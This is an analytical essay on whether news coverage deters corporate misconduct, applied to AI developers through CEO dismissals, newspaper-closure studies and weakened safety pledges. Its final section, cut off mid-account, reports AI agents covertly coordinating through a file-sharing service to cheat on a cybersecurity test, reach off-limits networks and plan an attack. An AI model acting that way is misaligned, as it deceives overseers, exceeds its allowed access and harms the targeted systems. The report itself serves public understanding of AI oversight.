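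*The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*, by Core, Guay and Larcker, examined more than 11,000 articles about chief executives' pay and found little evidence that negative coverage led to more departures. Activists' campaigns may account for some of the effect found in other studies. *The Role of Non-Governmental Organisations in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) found an association between these organisations' campaigns and forced turnover, and campaigners usually seek newspaper coverage.

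A dismissal may not make the company safer. In the study of 2,581 companies, replacing the chief executive after an incident did not reduce the number of incidents over the next four years or limit the damage to sales. A new chief executive inherits the same products and staff, and often the same incentives.

Boards can also punish caution. In *From a shareholder to stakeholder orientation*, Shin, Lee and Bansal (2022) studied large American companies from 1980 to 2015. They found that before the 2000s, chief executives with poor results were more likely to be dismissed if they had been active in social responsibility, but that after the early 2000s such activity made dismissal less likely. Hubbard et al. (2017), however, found that past spending on social responsibility still greatly increased the risk of dismissal when profits were poor. If that also applies to safety, a chief executive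 who delays a model for more testing risks dismissal, because directors may blame the delay if the company falls behind.

### Who could dismiss an AI developer's chief executive

These studies mostly cover listed companies whose directors can dismiss the chief executive if they want to. That isn't always true of AI developers.

| Developer | Who could remove its head | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
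| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors |
| SpaceX | The board | Elon Musk has the same power |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Researchers might follow Demis Hassabis out of the company |
| Anthropic | A majority of the seven directors, four of whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects | The founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
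| OpenAI | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation's directors have largely deferred to Sam Altman, and staff have already reversed one dismissal |

According to the study of 2,581 companies, chief executives who had been in office longer were more likely to lose their jobs after an incident, perhaps because they could not blame a predecessor. Zuckerberg's voting power makes him one of the most secure chief executives in the world, even though he has run Meta since 2004 and should be unusually vulnerable by that measure.

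Google DeepMind is the most conventional case, since Hassabis reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could replace him if a scandal threatened the rest of Google's business. Pichai's own position depends mainly on Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold a majority of the votes.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors could justify dismissing a chief executive who endangered the public even if shareholders were doing well. But that legal form doesn't require them to do so. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh the public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

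Anthropic's trustees might care about a story that investors ignore, but they elect directors and don't run the company. To get a response, they would have to persuade the existing directors to act or replace some of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also one of the founders who control the ordinary shareholder vote. No one has tested what would happen if the trust's directors tried to remove him.

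### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal authority over the company. Four of its six members decided to dismiss Altman: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, says that Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel on Friday 17 November, about to watch a Formula 1 race. He joined a video call, and Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out.

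The board said in its statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. Employees had to decide whether the board was right without knowing what it believed Altman had done.

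Reporters didn't know either, so over the weekend they mostly covered what they could find out, including investors' efforts to bring Altman back and his negotiations with the board. Investors had a lot at stake. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the company fell apart, those employees would lose the sale.

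On Monday Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The signers included Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whose signature came first and who had complained to the board about Altman's management.

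Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make employees stay and work for his successor. Microsoft was offering the staff jobs, and if they had accepted, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company.

The dismissal grew out of complaints from executives, not press coverage. The coverage that weekend probably helped Altman. Each report that investors wanted him back made his return seem more likely, which made it safer for an employee to sign the letter. The directors could have countered this by publishing their evidence, but they stayed silent, which left reporters with little to cover except the reaction to the dismissal.

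### What emerged about the dismissal

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the investigation, but it did not publish the full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

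Toner gave a different impression in a podcast interview that May. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. She also said that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. If she is right, safety was at least part of the reason they no longer trusted him.

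In an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo before the dismissal. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the other people involved. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal.

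The deposition establishes what information the directors had, but it doesn't prove that the accusations were true. If a newspaper had printed the memo on the first evening, employees could have weighed the accusations before signing the letter, and Murati might have found it harder to change sides. The employees would still have wanted to sell their shares, though, and most might have supported Altman anyway.

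Employees and investors can both make bad press damaging to a company. In this case they protected the chief executive from the board, because they thought they would lose more without him. A newspaper that wants directors to act may therefore have to convince the company's employees first.

### Cruise

Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Kyle Vogt resigned as chief executive of Cruise, the self-driving car company he had co-founded. Unlike OpenAI, Cruise was not forced to take its chief executive back.

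On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told reporters about the collision but did not mention the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the robotaxi moved again. Cruise disputed this but soon stopped running its driverless cars across the country.

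General Motors owned about 80% of Cruise, was covering its heavy losses and had its own reputation with car buyers to protect. Vogt left in November, and Cruise dismissed nine more executives in December. The company called Vogt's departure a resignation, but a researcher using Burke's method would have good reason to examine it more closely.

Reporters covered the accident heavily, but the regulator exposed the omission and had the power to take the cars off the road. The press may have made Cruise's conduct worse. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that executives had fixated on correcting the false impression in the press that the robotaxi had caused the original accident. They failed to tell the public about the part that was Cruise's fault.

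Cruise differed from OpenAI in several important ways. Its founder did not control the votes, it needed a permit to operate, and its parent had other businesses to protect. Among the AI developers, only Google DeepMind has a similar parent, and no regulator can yet block an AI model as easily as California suspended Cruise's permits.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

No chief executive of a major AI developer appears to have lost their job over safety coverage in 2025 or 2026. Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk stayed in charge through the controversies over Tumbler Ridge, Meta's chatbot rules and Grok's sexualised images.

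On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, which xAI then owned, and news outlets around the world reported it. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X the next day, but the *New York Times* reported that she had discussed leaving before the posts appeared, so the coverage may not have prompted her resignation. Musk, who controlled both X and Grok, kept his position.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 during a wider change of leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Denise Dresser, the company's revenue chief, left the following month. Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, a Romanian report, describes growing pressure on Altman as OpenAI prepared to list its shares. Neither departure has a clear connection to critical coverage, but a study that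 only counted executives who left in a bad year for publicity might include both.

The clearest link between a safety dispute and lost jobs involves people who had criticised the company. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports that the researchers warned their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

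An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI punished dissent or a genuine breach. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since outsiders discovered the agents' messages on the German wiki. But problems that leave no trace outside the company usually reach reporters through employees, who now have another reason to keep quiet.

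## Whether the threat of coverage prevents misconduct

Deterrence leaves nothing to report, so a researcher who collects news stories will miss every case in which it worked completely.

Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, explains the problem with a model of factories and local newspapers. A factory can use a clean production method or a cheaper dirty one. Residents cannot tell which it uses, but they buy less from it if a newspaper reports that it pollutes. If each newspaper i reports on a dirty factory with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability of at least one story is

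**P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

The factory chooses the clean method if P times the income it would lose after a story exceeds the extra cost of that method.

Suppose a clean production method costs a factory an extra $1 million, and a news story about its pollution would cost it $20 million. The factory will stay clean if polluting carries more than a 5% chance of a story. In towns where that chance is 10%, factories don't pollute, so newspapers have nothing to report. In towns where it is 2%, factories pollute, and newspapers catch one in 50. Someone who counted stories would find a few in the second group of towns and none in the first, where the press had prevented all the pollution.

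Researchers therefore look for cases where the threat has disappeared, as it did when CalPERS briefly stopped publishing the names of poorly run companies. Local newspaper closures provide many more.

### What happened when newspapers closed

Heese and colleagues used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties of at least $5,000 that 44 federal agencies imposed on companies. Their sample covers 26,450 violations from 2000 to 2017 at 10,647 facilities, such as factories, shops and mines, owned by 1,383 listed companies. More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety.

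Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily newspapers closed in counties that contained 1,357 of these facilities. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the three years before each closure with the three years after. The comparison group was facilities in the same state whose counties had not lost a newspaper. To account for possible company-wide policy changes, they also compared facilities of the same company in the same year, and the result was similar.

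After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

These percentages are easy to misread. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, and most had none. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every count and every penalty before taking logarithms. The 1.1% is therefore the rise in one plus the number of violations. When a facility goes from no violations to one, the logarithm of that sum rises from 0 to 0.69. The estimated average rise was 0.0106, which corresponds to

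**0.0106 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.015**

or about 1.5 extra violations a year for every 100 facilities. The same calculation for penalties, using the median penalty of about $15,000, gives 0.152 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 0.016, which is almost the same answer. Since 100 facilities normally had about 16 violations a year, the increase in violations was probably closer to a tenth than to 1%. Heese and colleagues take the gap between 1.1% and 15.2% as a sign that violations became more serious on average, but the gap would appear even if every additional violation were an ordinary one.

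Nearly all of the increase came from facilities of large companies and of companies that local newspapers had often written about. Other facilities in the same counties hardly changed. A town that loses its newspaper may also be in economic decline, which may lead struggling factories to cut corners with or without press coverage, but that decline should have affected the other facilities too.

The increase was also concentrated in counties with only one newspaper, although the paper's appendix defines this group as counties with three or fewer. Under Campa's formula, a closure reduces the chance of discovery more where there are fewer newspapers. If each newspaper has a 10% chance of discovering a violation, closing a county's only newspaper reduces the chance of discovery from 10% to zero, while closing one of ten reduces it from 65% to 61%.

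The researchers also used the arrival of Craigslist as an instrument, since it hurt newspapers but had no obvious direct effect on whether factories broke safety rules. Violations rose after the closures that Craigslist helped cause, which supports the main result. But its arrival raised the probability of a closure by less than half a percentage point, and that estimate is only weakly significant. Craigslist also took money from newspapers that survived, which presumably had fewer reporters afterwards. The method would wrongly attribute any resulting misconduct to closures. The instrument therefore provides some evidence that closures increase misconduct, but little evidence of how much.

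These figures count only violations that regulators detected. If newspapers had been helping regulators find violations, more misconduct would have gone undetected after a closure, and the true increase would be larger. More frequent inspections after a closure could also explain the increase, but Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections. They also found that toxic releases rose by about 18% after a newspaper closed, using data from 862 facilities that report their releases to the government every year. These data don't depend on inspectors finding violations.

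Some of the misconduct may have moved from other counties. A company with factories in several counties could shift its riskiest work to one that had lost its newspaper, so misconduct would rise there and fall elsewhere. Heese and colleagues cannot rule this out, although Campa found no sign that companies moved emissions between plants in this way.

### Financial advisers and toxic emissions

Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, studied 946,717 American financial advisers and 247 newspaper closures between 2011 and 2017. Their measure of misconduct included settling a customer's complaint, losing a job after allegations and receiving a penalty from a regulator. In an average year, 0.72% of advisers met this definition. After a newspaper closed, the probability rose by 19% of that rate, to about 0.86%. The effect was larger in counties with more elderly people and in counties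 with less educated residents.

Advisers also became less likely to lose their jobs after misconduct. Even in normal times only about half do, and an employer has less reason to dismiss someone if clients have not read about the offence. Closures therefore seem to reduce both the chance of being caught and the penalty that follows. The 19% may also be too low, because dismissal after allegations is one of the events counted as misconduct. If employers became more forgiving, some offences would have dropped out of the data.

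Clients could already look up an adviser's record on BrokerCheck, a free public website, but many didn't know about their advisers' past misconduct. Publishing these records did not replace a newspaper that people read. The safety frameworks and model reports that California's SB 53 requires from AI developers could have the same weakness, because few customers will read them unless a reporter finds something alarming.

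Emissions data support the same conclusion. Jiang and Kong (2024), in *Green dies in darkness?*, found that toxic emissions rose by 10% at plants in counties where newspapers closed, compared with plants the same companies owned elsewhere. The plants released more toxins for each unit they produced, but did not produce more goods. The spread of online media did not make up for the loss of the newspapers.

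*Press and leaks* (Campa, 2018), the published version of Campa's study, found that plants making consumer goods cut their emissions by 29% after newspapers covered them, relative to plants that received no coverage. Having more newspapers nearby was associated with lower emissions only in consumer-goods industries. These results suggest that the factories feared consumers' opinion. A factory that sells chemicals to other factories apparently had less to fear from the local paper, which fits the share-price evidence on pollution.

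The emissions that Campa studied were legal, so newspapers could influence conduct that broke no rule. This is the study's most relevant point for AI safety. The government helped by publishing an emissions figure for each plant every year, so a reporter could easily write that a refinery was the second-largest polluter in the county. Reporters who cover AI have no comparable figure.

### Press releases about workplace safety

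Unlike these studies, which show what happens when coverage disappears, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examines a sudden increase in coverage. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, made it a standard rule to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the rule, so managers learned of the new threat mainly by reading about a company that OSHA had penalized.

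Companies with large penalties are more dangerous than others, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Johnson instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres.

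Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gives the full calculation. OSHA did not follow its rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections near workplaces just above the cutoff found 0.45 fewer violations on average. The effect of an actual press release is therefore

**0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection**

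Without a press release, inspectors would have found about 2.4, so this is a reduction of 73%. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were.

The draft also reports fewer serious accidents, which matter more than violations. Among neighbours of workplaces just above the cutoff, inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital were 47% less common. This estimate must be too high. Crossing the cutoff produced a press release in only about a quarter of cases, so each release would have had to prevent more than 100% of serious accidents. A decrease is plausible, but these accidents are so rare that chance can easily distort the estimate of its size.

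According to the published study, OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft's figure was 40 or more, based on about 20 inspected workplaces near each case, each of which improved at least twice as much as it would have after its own inspection. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* show effects up to 50 kilometres away, so the 210 figure probably includes many more workplaces.

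Johnson concludes that managers were afraid of what workers would do with the news. A press release also reminds managers that inspectors are active, so they may have feared OSHA more than the newspapers, but Johnson gives two reasons to doubt this. Neighbouring workplaces did not focus on the violations that the press release described, as they might have if they were preparing for an inspection. They also improved only where unions were strong, although OSHA could fine companies anywhere. The two fears are hard to separate completely, because a strong union can also report hazards to OSHA.

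Companies seem to have taken the publicity seriously. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about a press release than a fine. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The older studies cover offences that are easy to recognise. A missing guardrail breaks the same rule in every factory, and a reporter doesn't need an expert to explain why it matters. There were also thousands of similar workplaces, the same offences recurred, and officials inspected the sites or collected data from them.

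Clear rules cover some of what AI developers do. For example, SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting incidents, and the European Union bans nudification tools. But no rule specifies how much testing is enough. SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so two companies can test their models very differently without either breaking the law.

**Routine inspection** of AI companies is mostly missing, and SB 53 does not provide for it. Inspections might not need to be frequent, since OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. They are useful to the press because they produce official findings about named companies, which newspapers can print with little risk. California's incident summaries may teach other developers about a danger, but because the summaries are anonymised, they give developers no reason to fear for their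 reputations.

Repeated offences help managers learn how likely they are to be caught. A chatbot answers millions of questions a day, so its developer soon learns which failures reach the newspapers. The developer learns less from major model releases, because they happen only a few times a year and each one is different. Managers who see a rival criticised for rushing a release can easily tell themselves that their own case is an exception.

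The small number of comparable sites is a more serious problem for researchers than for the press. Johnson's results suggest that news spreads well among nearby companies in the same industry, and the leading AI developers follow one another closely. The developers' own researchers are also scarce enough to have more bargaining power than most union members. This should make publicity effective when staff object to what a company is doing, but much less effective when they expect to gain from a faster release.

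The closure studies may not apply directly to companies that dozens of reporters follow. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* finds that after a local newspaper declined, companies' spending and effort on social responsibility depended on whether national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies still watched them. If one outlet stopped covering OpenAI, others would still report on its chatbots. But few reporters can judge whether a company has tested a model properly, so the closure studies may be more relevant to testing.

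### A prediction for each kind of safety conduct

If these conditions matter, the threat of coverage should affect some safety decisions much more than others.

| Safety conduct | Rule a reporter could cite | Can outsiders check? | Expected deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on public chatbots | Consumer protection law and some specific bans | Yes, by using the product | Strong for common failures, weak for rare ones |
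| Keeping published commitments | SB 53, for large developers' safety frameworks | Only if the promise is precise | Strong for a promise with a date or number, weak for a vague one |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines in California and the European Union | Only if the incident leaves traces outside the company | Moderate if it harms someone else, weak if it stays inside |
| Testing before release | Mainly the developer's own framework | Rarely, without a leak | Weak, unless the company skips a test it promised in writing |
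| Release decisions | Usually only what the developer has promised | The date is public, but the reasons are not | Weak |

Grok is a counterexample to the first prediction. It produced sexualised pictures of women and children a few months after the scandal over Meta's chatbot rules. The rules against such pictures of children were clear, and anyone on X could see the results, but Elon Musk had little to fear from bad press. The prediction should hold better for developers that need the goodwill of parents, schools and large businesses.

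OpenAI's silence about the German wiki shows how uncertain it is that the threat of coverage will make companies report incidents. The agents' messages were public, but perhaps the company's managers thought nobody would look at an obscure site for programmers. They now know that researchers search for such traces, so they should expect exposure more often. If the threat works, developers will increasingly announce such incidents before outsiders find them, but incidents that leave no trace outside the company will come to light no faster than before.

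More coverage of AI in general should make little difference to testing and release decisions. A manager who cuts a test from six weeks to two is no more likely to be caught because newspapers run more stories about chatbots. Deterrence would improve if the company had published the test's length in advance, or if an outside body had to confirm that the test took place.

### Signs that one developer's bad press changed a rival

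Johnson could measure deterrence across companies because hundreds of cases fell near the cutoff, but for AI developers there are only a few suggestive episodes.

The most promising case followed the coverage of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024. That July Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. That date was nine days after OpenAI finished backing down, and Anthropic's managers may plausibly have read the stories and checked their own contracts.

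But McCandlish was replying to a public accusation about Anthropic's own agreements, so by then the company was defending itself. The date comes only from Anthropic, which had a reason to show that it had acted before anyone complained. Anthropic could also have been responding to its own staff, who presumably talked with friends at OpenAI about the agreements there. Anthropic gave up very little by making the change, so even if the coverage caused it, similar coverage might not lead a rival to give up something valuable.

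The effect of Meta's bad press on other chatbot companies is even harder to isolate. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission also pressured several of them directly, so any company that later protected teenagers better may have been responding to those officials, or to lawsuits over its own products.

The audit of face-analysis software offers some evidence that coverage of one company does not deter others. Amazon and Kairos could have read about the three competitors that the first audit named, but six months later their own products still made many errors on women with darker skin, whatever their error rates had been before.

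A dated internal message would be much better evidence than any of these episodes, particularly if it showed a manager cancelling a plan because of what had just happened to a competitor. The lawsuits against AI developers may eventually make such messages public.

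## Whether companies change what they do or only what they show

A company that wants bad coverage to stop can fix the problem or make a symbolic response, which is a statement, policy or appointment that answers critics without changing the conduct they objected to. Executive pay is a good place to look for symbolic responses because newspapers criticise it every year and listed American companies have to publish the figures.

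### Executive pay after bad press

In *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation*, Core, Guay and Larcker compared each chief executive's pay with what they would expect from the company's size, growth, performance and industry. They call the difference excess pay. Newspapers were fairly good at spotting it, since negative coverage rose with excess pay but not with expected pay. There were exceptions. Thomas Siebel of Siebel Systems received no pay in 2002, yet newspapers ran 65 negative articles about his pay the next year, apparently because he had cashed in options from earlier years. Greg Reyes of Brocade received about $370 million in 2001 and no negative coverage.

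Excess pay did tend to fall after criticism, and an earlier study of 186 chief executives had found smaller pay rises after critical articles. But unusually high pay tends to fall the next year anyway. Suppose that a chief executive who normally earns $5 million gets a one-off grant that takes the total to $15 million. Newspapers complain, and the next year's pay is $5 million, just as it would have been if nobody had complained. Once Core and colleagues allowed for this tendency, the effect of the press disappeared. Larcker concluded that the articles seemed to be "largely 'fun' reading with no impact", according to Stanford GSB's *Excessive Executive Pay Makes Headlines, But So What?*

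The economists suggest three explanations. Companies that overpay may be badly governed and therefore ignore outsiders. Executives may persuade directors that the press exaggerates, which is easier when some of the articles are as weak as those about Siebel. Or companies that fear criticism may already have held pay down, in which case the study would miss the deterrent effect of the press.

Kuhnen and Niessen (2012), in *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation*, found that between 1992 and 2008 the press criticised stock options more than any other part of executive pay. After more negative coverage, companies granted fewer options but raised salary and other kinds of pay that were less controversial, and total pay did not change. The shift was larger where companies, chief executives and boards had more reason to worry about their reputations. The study compared parts of pay within the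 same company and year, so a generally bad year for the company cannot easily explain the result.

Whether a company's response to criticism is symbolic depends on what the critics wanted. Replacing $2 million of an executive's options with $2 million of salary does nothing for critics who thought the executive earned too much, but it is a real change for those who objected to options. That change may be harmful, since salary doesn't depend on the share price. An AI developer that answers complaints about inadequate testing by moving staff from secret tests to published ones would similarly be replacing one kind of testing with another.

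### Boards that look independent

Reporters can count a board's outside directors but can rarely tell how hard those directors question the chief executive. Bednar (2012), in *Watchdog or Lapdog?*, found that companies got more favourable coverage when their boards became more independent on paper. Directors usually count as independent on paper if they don't work for the company or do business with it, though they may still be friends with the chief executive.

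Core and colleagues describe a study which found that boards *Business Week* had listed among the worst were more likely than others to replace the chief executive and to appoint more outside directors. Replacing a chief executive is a serious step, but adding directors may have improved the board's next ranking more than it improved the company. Dissatisfied investors could also have forced both changes.

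*Burr Under the Saddle* (Bednar, Boivie and Prince, 2013) found that companies made bigger strategic changes after more negative coverage. A strategic change, such as moving money from advertising to research, is too expensive to be just for show, but it may have little to do with the criticism. A developer criticized for an unsafe chatbot might put its money into a coding product instead of making the chatbot safer.

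### How to tell the difference

Differences in cost can help separate real changes from symbolic ones. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $5 million to a developer. Publishing a safety policy costs $1 million, so careful and careless developers both do it, and the public cannot tell them apart. Letting an outsider read all the test records costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $8 million, because the outsider would find that the careless developer had skipped tests. Only the careful developer agrees, so the public can infer from its agreement that it is careful.

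Outside verification matters because a company can announce an expensive change and then not make it. The verifier needs access to the evidence and must be able to publish an unwelcome conclusion without losing future work.

The other test is whether a promise lasts after reporters have moved on. One that a company then drops was not worth much, even if managers meant it when they made it. But circumstances change, and a company should not fail this test for replacing a bad rule with a better one.

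### The retreat from promises to pause

On 7 July 2026 NPR reported that leading AI companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols. Iowa Public Radio carried the story as *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The study was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which Axios covered the same day in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

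The institute collected companies' documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent nine developers a survey, which five answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

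Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some said that whether they paused would depend on what competitors did. Over the same period, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, these four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

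The grades call for some caution because the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves and admits that it often could not distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Axios notes that several of the experts share the institute's fears about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare a company's old promise with its new one.

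Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He gave no example of a changed decision, and the developers had weakened their promises while the institute was grading them twice a year.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards a model would need after crossing each one. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the new version with the earlier ones.

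| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards were not ready, with an exception if competitors lacked similar ones | No promise |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

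Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition".

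These reasons are plausible, since a company that pauses while rivals continue may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to. The promise had an exception for competitors, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe it was firmer than it was. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

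Anthropic's record on the three tests is mixed. Its existing safeguards cost money and have survived, but it dropped its promise to pause before keeping it became expensive. Verification remains limited. An outside reviewer has to examine a risk report only under narrow conditions, which Anthropic's models had not met as of February, though the company was already running trial reviews.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. Customers do not seem to have minded, since many people switched to Claude days later because of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May, but in July the institute was still asking it to reverse the retreat on pausing.

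The episode also shows a weakness in the prediction that precise promises deter misconduct. Breaking a written promise makes a damaging story, but a company that expects to break one can withdraw it first. The press then reports on a revised document, which is less alarming than the release of a dangerous model.

### Stories that changed little

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it.

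That summer five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the promise. He replied publicly that it would devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety work across the whole company. This sounds larger than the original promise but is much harder to check, because such work could include stopping a chatbot from using offensive language, which also makes it a better product. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept either promise.

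The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised fifth would be 2% of the new total.

In the second story, from April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models for serious risks, where they had once had months. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model. Testers got six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster.

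OpenAI released o3 within a week of the story. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time. The day before the release, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must have drafted the revision before the story appeared, but the story evidently did not make it reconsider.

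By 2026 the institute's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. That may be a real improvement, but it does not resolve the complaint in the *Financial Times*, because a developer can run more kinds of test and still leave too little time for each.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, saying the release was experimental. Technology reporters pointed out the omission in early April, and Google published a short report in mid-April that critics said contained little detail. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment on AI safety. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November, it published the model's documentation at once.

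The coverage may have helped, but the law was changing too. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August, and in September California had passed SB 53, which requires a report with each new model. Google also had the easiest problem to fix. It needed to publish a document sooner, whereas OpenAI would have had to give up computing power or delay a release.

### The Hugging Face breach and its review

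OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. According to Nolan, the agents responsible had used an OpenAI file-sharing service as a message board, where they worked out how to cheat on their cybersecurity test. They found ways to reach networks and websites that were supposed to be off limits, and then planned the attack.

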